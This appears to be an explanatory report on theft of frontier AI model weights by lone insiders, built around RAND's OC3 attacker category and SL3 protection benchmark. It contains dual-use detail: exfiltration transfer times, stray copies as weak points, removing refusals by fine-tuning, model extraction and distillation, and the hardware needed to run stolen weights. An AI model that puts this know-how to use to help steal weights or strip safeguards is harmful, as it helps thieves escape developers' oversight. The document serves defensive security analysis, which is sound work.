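# Theft of frontier AI model weights by a lone insider: the OC3 threat category and the defences against it

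## Model weights and the employees who can reach them

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is in practice a very big collection of numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights by training the model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and then keeps them on servers that answer customers' questions. Anyone who copies the weights and has computers to run them on also has the model. Theft of the weights is therefore a serious security risk for companies that build frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time), and some of the people best placed to steal them are the companies' own employees.

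A lone insider is an employee or contractor who acts without accomplices or outside backing. They have little money, but they start with access that an outside hacker might spend months trying to get. Much of the vocabulary for this risk comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity and puts insiders in the third, OC3, with organised cybercriminals. SL3 is the level of protection that can probably stop OC3 attackers.

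### What a copy gives its holder

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and the constants it adds, which engineers call biases. The weights start out random. Training software then repeatedly compares the network's predictions with real data and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in those data centres, though some researchers still had copies on their laptops.

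Using a model's weights takes far fewer resources than producing them. According to RAND, someone who already has a copy also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fill. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write (a thousand tokens is about 750 words). That figure is for a busy service. A person working alone would typically have to rent a server with several AI chips just to load a frontier model, though this would still cost very little compared with training. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that some skill in machine learning is also necessary.

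Someone who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's restrictions on its use. A company can monitor the requests that reach its servers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines, where the company can't see how it is used. The company also trains its models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. According to Nevo, people found after Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023 that they could get round refusals added by training.

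The developer cannot take back a stolen copy. The theft leaves the original in place, and whoever holds the copy can easily duplicate it. Once several people have it, shutting down one server will not remove the rest. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly: Meta's Llama and Miqu, from the French company Mistral. Neither company had guarded its model closely. Meta was giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Although the leaks are good evidence that a published copy stays in circulation, they are weak evidence of how hard it is to steal a well-guarded model.

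Stolen weights become outdated as newer models appear, but Nevo told the interviewer that how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. A thief seeking a commercial or strategic lead will lose it, while one who wants a model's help in doing serious harm has no reason to care that a better model exists. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-scoring models were closed, the next four were open (anyone could download their weights), and open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, someone who steals a model already on sale gets a lead of a few months over what the public can download for free, and a longer one if the developer has not yet released the model.

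### How large the file is

Engineers call the individual weights and biases parameters, and the size of the file follows from how many there are and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers of closed models seldom publish the count, which makes open models the best guide. Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At 16 bits each, a common format, the sum is

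1,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

At 4 bits each it is

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB).

Four bits can express only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the smaller file is a rounded version of the larger one. The model loses some quality in the rounding, but RAND judges that 4-bit versions perform decently and advises defenders to assume that a thief would take one.

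The file might shrink further. Many frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on any given piece of text. RAND thinks it possible that a quarter of the weights would be enough for dangerous capabilities, which for the 4-bit file comes to 125 GB. Nevo offered a more extreme case in which the thief takes one of a model's eight experts, or 62.5 GB of the 4-bit file. This is speculative, because in most such models the experts are pieces of each layer and share other components, so an eighth of the file would not necessarily work by itself. RAND's rule of thumb is to treat the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory, which for this 2 TB model is at most 200 GB.

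At all of these sizes, the weights are far too large for a person to memorise or write down, but they are not large for ordinary storage, since a portable drive can hold 2 TB. How much protection their size gives depends on how tightly the developer limits the data leaving its systems.

### Where the weights are used, and by whom

In August 2024 Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. He named model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks. These groups work in different settings. RAND distinguishes five in which a developer has to protect weights. It does not list the staff for each, but the work involved makes it fairly clear who they are.

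Training creates the weights. The researchers who run the training job handle them, and so do the engineers who maintain the computing cluster and its storage. Multiple copies exist from the start, because a long run saves its state at intervals in case a machine fails.

The research setting covers experiments on existing models, such as fine-tuning and interpretability. Researchers have the strongest case for direct access to the weights, and copies also tend to multiply in this setting. RAND notes that researchers may put the weights on a separate server just to use them, which leaves copies that nobody tracks. Popular debugging and interpretability software also gives its user the full weights. People disagree about whether the research needs this access. Some employees RAND interviewed complained about the idea of working only through pre-approved code, while Nevo thinks good tools could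 meet most needs without letting anyone read the full weights.

Internal deployment is the company's own use of its models. Much of the staff may use the model every day without access to the weights, because they type in text and get text back, much as a customer does. The engineers who install the model on the servers and keep it running have deeper access.

Much the same is true of the public API, the online connection that customers' software uses to send requests. Customers reach the weights only indirectly, even when they pay to fine-tune a model on their own data. Production engineers and the staff who manage storage settings have more direct access. The public API differs in that it has to be online at all hours, and RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate the machines behind it.

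In on-premises deployment, a client runs the model on its own equipment, so the developer's security depends on people it did not hire and cannot supervise, such as the client's system administrators. Mistral's model Miqu leaked in a similar way. Mistral had distributed it quite freely to clients, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of one of them for putting it online.

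### Malicious, careless and impersonated insiders

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises. The term covers contractors as well as employees, and it includes people who have no password to the weights, such as cleaners and maintenance workers who can enter rooms containing sensitive machines. RAND counts this kind of physical access among the ways an attacker can get in.

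A malicious insider knowingly misuses that access, but RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who make mistakes or neglect basic precautions. In a 2023 incident that RAND cites, AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, which is enough space for nineteen copies of Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits. A careless insider can similarly leave model weights where somebody else can find them.

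An outsider with stolen credentials is a different threat from an insider, but the two may be hard to tell apart because the system records a familiar account doing what it is allowed to do. In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, the attackers began with an out-of-date media program on the personal computer of an employee, who was a victim. RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them, which is clearly true of restrictions on what any account can do with the weights. Other defences work against only one of the two threats. A hardware security key can stop a thief who has learned a password but not the key's rightful owner, and a background check on the owner doesn't help a company identify who might steal the account.

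The lone insider is malicious and self-directed. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, threatened or trained for the theft has the same access, but the service may supply the planning, money and technical skill, so a defence that would stop the employee alone could fail.

### Why RAND chose the weights

One of the two reasons RAND gives for concentrating on weights over an AI company's other assets is that they embody the whole investment. Producing them takes vast computing power, training data and a long list of technical improvements, and a thief gets the weights without having to repeat any of this, as a competitor otherwise would. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and a rumoured 10 TB or more of training data for GPT-4.

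The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most of the alternatives. A description of the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the developer may never have had exclusive control of it. Weights fill terabytes, and most of the people who work with them do not need unrestricted read access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of know-how, draws the same contrast between weights, which a company can gather on secured servers, and ideas, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It adds that the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

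This second reason seems sound, but it describes what a company could do. Hundreds of people had access in 2024, which suggests that companies had not yet done it. The reason also depends on models staying large. RAND acknowledges that limits on outgoing data may no longer be a workable defence if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

The report took more than a year. An interim version came out in 2023, and Nevo told VentureBeat (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*) that he was mainly worried about future models, which he thought could plausibly have significant importance for national security within two years. For the final version, the team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments,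 six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two were insider-threat specialists. The team also drew on several hundred written sources.

From this material RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, each a way of getting closer to the weights, and asked the experts how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each one. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The published scores are informed judgements, not measured success rates. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions and says that the experts do not all support every conclusion. Only two of the 32 experts were insider specialists, but the group came to agree that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. The experts also agreed more closely about what attackers can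 do in the categories up to OC3 than about the state agencies above it.

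## What OC3 and SL3 mean

OC3 is a category of attacker, and SL3 is a level of protection. People often speak of "the OC3 security level", usually meaning SL3. The two are easy to confuse because *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) numbers each of RAND's five security levels after the category of attacker it should stop: SL1 for OC1, SL2 for OC2 and so on. A laboratory can reach SL3 but cannot be "at OC3", because an employee who plans to copy the weights is an OC3 attacker however good the laboratory's security is.

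RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. It also gives each level a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that RAND estimates would achieve this.

### The five categories of attacker

The categories apply to operations, so the same group can appear in several of them. Experienced hackers who launch the same attack indiscriminately at many targets are running an OC1 operation. They could be running an OC3 operation if they spent months on a single laboratory. Nevo and colleagues offer the category titles only as intuitive examples, and the definitions override them.

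| Category | Title | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in the field | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
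| OC3 (syndicates) | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 (insiders) | Same category | Far less expertise than the ten professionals | No figure | Far fewer resources, no figure | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
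| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The amounts are rough upper limits. An operation that costs $200,000 and takes five people three months is still OC3, because it exceeds what an OC2 attacker could manage. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, so no natural gap separates a strong OC3 operation from a weak OC4 one.

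Attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access, and Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that ranking them on a single scale is a simplification. The simplification does little harm for most attackers, since money, people and skill tend to go together. Insiders are an exception because they have a lot of access but few of the other resources.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions without changes in July 2026, so the 2024 thresholds are still RAND's current ones.

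### Why syndicates and insiders share a category

The outsiders in OC3 include world-renowned criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and companies that practise industrial espionage. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. RAND sets no budget, timeframe or skill level for insiders. A lone insider clearly fits the category, but RAND does not define "significant access", so the definition does not separate a dangerous insider from an employee with almost no access.

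These two kinds of attacker have little in common. Nevo and colleagues explain in a footnote that RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND puts no figures on this comparison.

Because the overlap is partial, a laboratory can stop one kind of attacker and not the other. Suppose a laboratory installs security updates within days, gives every employee a hardware security key and has excellent staff monitoring its network, but lets two hundred researchers open the weight files directly. A criminal group might spend its million dollars and fail to get the weights, while any of the researchers could copy them. Suppose another laboratory lets its staff use the weights only through a narrow, closely monitored program, but runs the program on a server with known, unfixed flaws. An employee with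 no hacking skills could not copy the weights, but experienced intruders could take over the server and read them.

Neither laboratory is at SL3, because RAND built the SL3 benchmark by combining the measures needed against every attacker in the OC3 group. RAND's definition is less clear, since it describes a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and "or" could mean that thwarting one of them is enough.

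Laboratories that are strong against hackers and weak against their own staff are probably more common than the reverse. RAND's two levels below SL3 deal only with outsiders, so a company that works its way up the scale builds defences against outsiders first.

This limits what an outsider can conclude when a company says it has "SL3 security". The company might mean that it has put the benchmark measures in place, that it believes it would stop OC3 attackers with other measures, or that its defences against hackers meet that standard but it has not yet dealt with insiders. Only the first two are consistent with RAND's usage. Nevo and colleagues did not intend the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and they expect security teams to adapt them. A regulator or customer concerned about theft by employees would therefore have to ask about insiders specifically.

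A further ambiguity dates from 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They named these insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5 and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. A company could reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, and their example is WSL4 with ISL2. The relevant level for theft of the weights is WSL3, the new name for the 2024 SL3.

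### How RAND assigns a measure to a level

A rule connects the levels and the attacker categories through the experts' scores for each attack vector. The scores run from 1 to 5, and 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%. RAND counts a vector as feasible for a category if the score is above 1. A measure against that vector then belongs at the lowest level whose attackers can feasibly use it:

level of a measure = the smallest *k* for which the score of its vector at OC*k* is above 1.

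Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Placing a trained agent in a job at the laboratory scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures against that start at SL4. SL3 adds more new threats than any other level. Of the 38 vectors, the rule places ten at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, a military takeover, at SL5.

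A vector with a score of 1 can still succeed. If five independent attempts each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Nevo and colleagues also note that the overall likelihood of success is higher when many attempts are likely.

The bigger problem for studying lone insiders is that each OC3 score represents whichever OC3 attacker is best at that attack. A measure may be in the SL3 benchmark because a criminal syndicate could exploit its absence, even if hardly any employee could. The scores alone therefore cannot show which SL3 measures a laboratory would need if employees were its only concern.

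The rule is best understood as a starting point for the benchmarks, which RAND revised through repeated consultation with experts. RAND also considered how measures interact and the need for defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection. The resulting benchmarks sometimes depart from the rule. For example, planting a malicious portable device, such as a doctored USB cable, scores 2 even for amateurs, so the rule would put the defences at SL1. RAND instead introduces staff training about untrusted devices at SL2 and the disabling of USB ports for unapproved devices at SL3.

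### The SL3 benchmark

SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2, such as encrypting the stored weights, keeping them off laptops and logging all access to them. The table below summarises what SL3 adds. RAND does not separate measures against syndicates from measures against insiders, so the last column is an inference from what each measure does.

| Area | What SL3 adds | Mainly useful against |
|---|---|---|
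| Weight storage | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure uses | Both |
| Permitted interfaces | Authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Insiders, and outsiders using their accounts |
| Access control | Access only for people with a concrete need; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Insiders, and outsiders using their accounts |
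| Monitoring | Automated alerts for unusual activity, manual checks, comparison of software with a trusted copy | Both |
| Physical security | At least two locked or staffed entrances before the servers; regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices | Both |
| Model protection | Filters for hostile inputs and limits on requests from one account | Outsiders |
| Software and devices | Critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems | Outsiders |
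| Suppliers | Security comparable to the laboratory's own wherever a supplier could reach sensitive material | Both |
| Personnel | An insider threat programme, with vetting, training and ways to report concerns | Insiders |
| Testing | Attacks by an elite outside team that has the system's code and employee credentials | Both |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | Both |
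| Defence in depth | Two independent layers, each able to hold if the other fails completely | Both |

The benchmark also draws on two sets of American rules for contractors. The first, NIST SP 800-171, covers companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The second is the top level of the Defense Department's certification scheme, CMMC, which the department had not finished defining when RAND wrote.

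Most of the listed measures would be worthwhile even for a laboratory that trusted its staff completely, which gives some support to RAND's decision to group the two kinds of attacker. However, the three rows on interfaces, access and personnel contain the measures that apply most directly to a researcher who wants to copy the weights. A laboratory could adopt everything in the other nine rows and appear well advanced while making the theft barely any harder for that researcher. Nevo and colleagues warn more generally that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness against another.

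The staffing requirement shows how demanding the level is. A company of 200 people would need 24 in security, or 12% of its staff, because the minimum is two dozen. Five percent of staff exceeds that minimum only when a company has more than 480 employees.

### Who counts as an OC3 insider

The senior researcher is the easiest case because it is RAND's own example. The claim that insiders have much less expertise than a syndicate still needs careful reading, because the comparison is with ten information security professionals. A senior researcher may know little about breaking into computers but a great deal about running and modifying models, so the lack of expertise is mainly a handicap in getting past the defences and matters much less once the researcher has the weights.

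A security administrator, who manages permissions, monitoring or the software that guards the weights, may be as experienced as any member of a criminal group. But one administrator has less time and money than ten such people, so OC3 is the closest fit. From SL2 upwards, RAND treats changes to any code or settings that affect security as sensitive, like access to the weights. At SL3, a change to sensitive code requires a second person's approval, with no way round it. But SL3 still relies largely on software for these protections, and RAND moves the critical ones into hardware only at SL4, so an administrator who controls that software is probably the hardest insider for an SL3 system to stop.

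Contractors with a desk and an account at the laboratory count as insiders. A supplier's employee, such as a technician at the cloud company whose data centre holds the weights, is harder to classify, because RAND refers to insiders "within the organization" and lists vendors with access to information among supply chain attacks. The SL3 benchmark covers the technician either way, because it requires suppliers with this kind of access to match the laboratory's security.

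The choice of label can matter more in a company's own policy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that the word "insiders" in that policy does not cover employees of Amazon or Google. If that reading is correct, neither a promise about insiders nor an exception for them extends to a cloud provider's staff.

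Former employees whose accounts still work fit only one of RAND's attacker groups, the OC3 insiders, because OC1 and OC2 attackers and OC3 syndicates all start with no access to the organisation. The measures that would stop them begin at SL2, where the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. An account that still works after its owner has left is therefore a failure at that level. SL3 adds a safeguard by making permissions expire unless someone renews them.

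Once the laboratory closes a former employee's account, that person is an outsider who knows how the systems work. RAND's thresholds don't account for such knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate attack vector, but they added it to cover algorithmic insights, which people can remember after they leave. Their experts thought this vector was feasible for even the weakest category of attacker.

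In all four cases, what a person can access is a better guide than their job title or contract. Nevo and colleagues likewise advise readers to choose the category that best fits the operation, then adjust the defences where the real threat differs from the definition.

### Insiders at the other levels

SL2 does not aim to protect against insiders, though RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. Some SL2 measures, such as logging access and keeping the weights off laptops, would still hinder an insider. But a laboratory can fully meet the SL2 benchmark while many of its employees are able to copy the weights, because RAND allows the whole relevant development team to have access.

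The levels above SL3 have to stop insiders, because each attacker category by definition has all the capacities of the ones below it. OC3 includes a skilled syndicate without access and an insider who has access but not much skill. An OC4 operation has both skill and access, so SL4 must deal with the combination as well as with the lone employee. SL4 keeps every SL3 control, adds a more advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity, and raises the number of independent layers from two to four. SL5 requires eight layers and, outside of production use, keeps the weights on an isolated network with rules strict enough to prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

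SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to draw up a technical standard for SL5, the highest security level. The project has more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, national security, and the chip and data centre industries. The paper lists insider security as one of four components, alongside cyber, physical and supply chain security.

A laboratory therefore needs SL3 to defend against a lone insider, and a higher level to defend against an insider backed by a state. A laboratory that aims for SL4 or SL5 because it fears foreign governments still needs the measures against its own employees.

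### What the experts disagreed about

The people Nevo and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details of SL3. Some thought it should be slightly more or less demanding overall, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, with views ranging from the belief that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

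Experts disagreed about several measures that matter against insiders. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the laboratory cut the number of people with access to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also argued heatedly about limits on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought these limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The SL3 benchmark even includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, although many experts believe decoys don't work.

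RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belong in a benchmark than about which matter most. This makes partial compliance hard to interpret. If a laboratory has adopted four-fifths of the SL3 measures, there is no expert consensus on whether the missing fifth is a formality or is essential to stopping a thief.

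## What one employee would have to do to take the weights

To steal a model's weights, an employee has to reach a copy, obtain it in readable form, move it out of the company's control and finish before anyone intervenes. The employee then has to run the model or pass it on. The theft fails if the company reliably blocks any one of the steps before the copy leaves.

Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain, and RAND's attack vectors are ways of moving along it. Blocking one step is enough to stop the thief, but most steps have several routes through them, and the company has to close every one. This is consistent with what Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, that security is "roughly a weakest link kind of game".

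### From an account to a copy outside the company

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, notes that insiders have the greatest advantage at the start of an attack, because they already have credentials and know the systems. Some researchers and engineers can already open the weight files, but other employees would need further permissions or a less carefully guarded copy.

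Such copies can include researchers' untracked duplicates, backups and files left over from training. RAND cites Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user data in a less secure part of the company's systems. Experts also told RAND that a few people, for example in operations or legal departments, may have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys. This particularly worried RAND because such access bypasses many other defences. Keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and regularly removing unneeded permissions all help.

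Encrypting the stored weights is a serious obstacle to someone who steals a drive without the key, but it does little to stop a researcher who has permission to read them, because the system decrypts the file whenever that person's work requires it. RAND's SL3 introduces a more relevant control, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them directly. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, even from the people who administer the machine. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right direction, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use.

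To move the copy out, the employee needs a channel with enough capacity and too little supervision. Even a large model can be transferred quickly over a fast connection. Mistral Large 4, at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 500 GB, or 4,000 gigabits. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about 67 minutes, and a connection ten times faster would take less than seven. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research "in minutes". That is plausible for a model of this size, but only if the employee can use a fast connection and nothing restricts the flow. A company can prevent the transfer by capping outgoing data and by taking physical measures such as disabling ports and searching for unauthorised devices.

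The transfer time also determines how quickly the company has to react. An insider's login looks normal, and so may the first part of the copying. Even at SL1, the company logs who opened the weights, but reading the log a week later can only identify the thief. To prevent the loss, the company has to detect and stop the transfer within those 67 minutes, or within seven. SL2 requires a qualified response team on call at all hours, and SL3 adds automated detection of unusual activity. Slower connections give both more time to work. If the company cut the speed of the one-gigabit connection a hundredfold, the same transfer would take more than four and a half days.

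Once the copy is outside the company, the developer has lost control of it, whether or not the thief can run it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss of control to distinguish theft from sabotage and misuse inside the company.

### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND scores the attack vectors from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in bands of 20 percentage points. Six of the OC3 scores are especially relevant to theft by employees.

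| Attack vector | What the attacker does | OC3 score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding access | Uses some illegitimate access to gain more | 5 | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades an employee, or works with one who already has a grievance or cause | 4 | 60–80% |
| Extortion | Threatens an employee, or the employee's friends or family | 4 | 60–80% |
| Less secure extra copies | Finds a copy outside the main, protected store | 3 | 40–60% |
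| Direct physical access | Gets to a sensitive machine, for example as a cleaner or maintenance worker | 3 | 40–60% |
| Candidate placement | Trains a loyal agent and gets that person hired | 1 | Up to 20% |

Outsiders use bribery, extortion and candidate placement to gain an insider. A company can use the scores for these methods to judge, to some extent, how easily a criminal group could recruit or plant an employee, but it can learn very little from them about an employee who acts alone. For instance, the score of 1 for candidate placement reflects the cost of preparing an agent in advance, so it does not mean that new recruits are unlikely to turn against the company.

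### Why a score is not a lone insider's odds

The 5 for expanding access does not mean that an employee has a better than 80% chance of stealing the weights. RAND's notes on the scores give three reasons why.

RAND imagines the victim as an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Such a company might take two weeks to install software updates, accept text messages as a second proof of identity and check its own systems for weaknesses once a year. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, however, RAND assumes that the victim has that defence. A frontier laboratory is probably harder to steal from. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on the security of internal models, judges that the frontier companies are broadly at SL3. If so, many of the scores are too high for them, though it is unclear by how much. The commentary also lists several security lapses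 at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry.

Each score also reflects the best OC3 attacker for that method, who is often not an insider. Expanding access scores 2 for amateurs, 3 for a capable professional working alone and 5 for OC3. Criminal groups probably account for much of the jump to 5, and a researcher who has never broken into a computer would do worse. It is hard to guess how much worse, because the researcher starts with an account and knows where things are.

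Finally, RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights. The thief may still have most of the work to do. Suppose that an employee has an 80% chance of gaining the access needed to reach a copy, and then an even chance at each of three further steps: making it readable, moving it out and finishing in time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the theft is

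0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

If the chance at each of the three further steps is 90%, the result is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

These figures are invented, but they show that the same score can correspond to very different risks. RAND does not publish odds for the whole chain.

All three reasons suggest that the scores overstate the danger from one employee. But for some employees, the scores leave out the most dangerous possibility, which is that a person with permission to read the weights simply copies them. The closest of the 38 vectors is bribes and cooperation, which covers disgruntled employees but assumes that they are helping someone else. RAND says that insider threats run through many of its categories, but a researcher who can already open the files does not need to expand access, find a stray copy or enter a server room. That person's chance of success depends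 on the controls on copying the weights and taking them out, and the column contains no figure for it.

The scores also combine difficulty with willingness. RAND asked whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and the risk. A method can therefore score low because attackers think it too risky, and that score may understate the threat from an employee who no longer cares about getting caught.

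### A researcher and an engineer

A researcher with broad permission to read the weights can pose a very different threat from a product engineer at the same company who can only type text into the model and read its answers.

| Step | Researcher with read access | Engineer who can only query the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a copy | Does so as part of the job | Needs new permissions or a badly guarded copy |
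| Obtain it in readable form | The system decrypts it | Needs permission to read it, or the key |
| Move it out | Needs a large channel that nobody controls | Needs the same |
| Finish in time | Opening the weights looks normal, but sending them elsewhere may not | Any attempt to open the weights is unusual |
| Run it | Probably knows the architecture and has the skills | May need help with both |

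The researcher starts with the first two steps complete. The engineer has to begin with the kind of attack that RAND scores, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. An engineer may also try other ways to get more than the job allows. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused a former member of an OpenAI product team of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The alleged plan would have yielded conversations, which do not contain a model's weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers are calling for tighter controls on what employees can access.

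The engineer could also try to learn about the weights from the model's answers. One of the two methods RAND lists is model extraction, in which the attacker works backwards from many answers to the weights that produced them. RAND gives this a score of 1 for OC3, but the experts' views ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which links tokens to the numbers inside the network. This is far short of recovering the complete weights.

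In model distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers so that it imitates the original. RAND scored the feasibility of this method at 2, or 20% to 40%, in 2024. A successful attacker gets only an imitation and has to pay for the training. RAND expects the feasibility of both methods to change quickly, so its scores may already be out of date. Neither method requires a job at the company, since customers can query the model too. An employee's advantage would be access to unreleased models or looser limits on the number of queries.

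That advantage can matter even without a theft. Delaney and colleagues note that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. An engineer who can query such a version could misuse it without copying the weights.

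Outsiders can sometimes get the same kind of access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. This was access to the model, not possession of its weights.

The company largely decides how much the researcher's access differs from the engineer's. Under SL3, even authorised users cannot directly read any copy of the weights, so the researcher is in a position much closer to the engineer's. A regulator would therefore learn very little from a total for "employees with access to the model". Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies count the people at each level of access and report the numbers to regulators. They also want companies to keep their reports on insider defences from the public, because a malicious employee could use the details as a guide.

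### What the thief needs afterwards

After leaving with the file, the employee would most obviously need hardware to run the model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the 500 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would need at least seven of them and the full 2 TB version at least 25. Renting the chips from a cloud company would leave records that could help an investigator, but it is not much of a barrier.

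The thief also needs code that arranges the weights in the right architecture and runs them. A researcher who worked on the model probably knows the architecture already. Free software runs many open models, but adapting it to a closed model with an unusual design could take considerable work. If the stolen version is helpful-only, the thief does not have to train away the refusals.

Selling the weights is harder. *AI Security Priorities* puts their commercial value at potentially billions of dollars, but that is what they might be worth to a company with customers, engineers and data centres. A lone seller should expect far less. An established company would take a large legal risk by buying them. Any buyer would want proof that the file was genuine before paying, and the seller could not easily tell a real buyer from an investigator.

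There is also no known sale from which to estimate a price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Llama and Miqu leaks don't contradict this, because they came from people the developers had given the weights to. The finding doesn't rule out thefts that nobody has discovered or disclosed.

These difficulties probably deter some employees who want money, particularly those with no contacts who could use a model. They matter less to an employee with a patient buyer or a sponsor, because the file does not deteriorate, though it becomes outdated.

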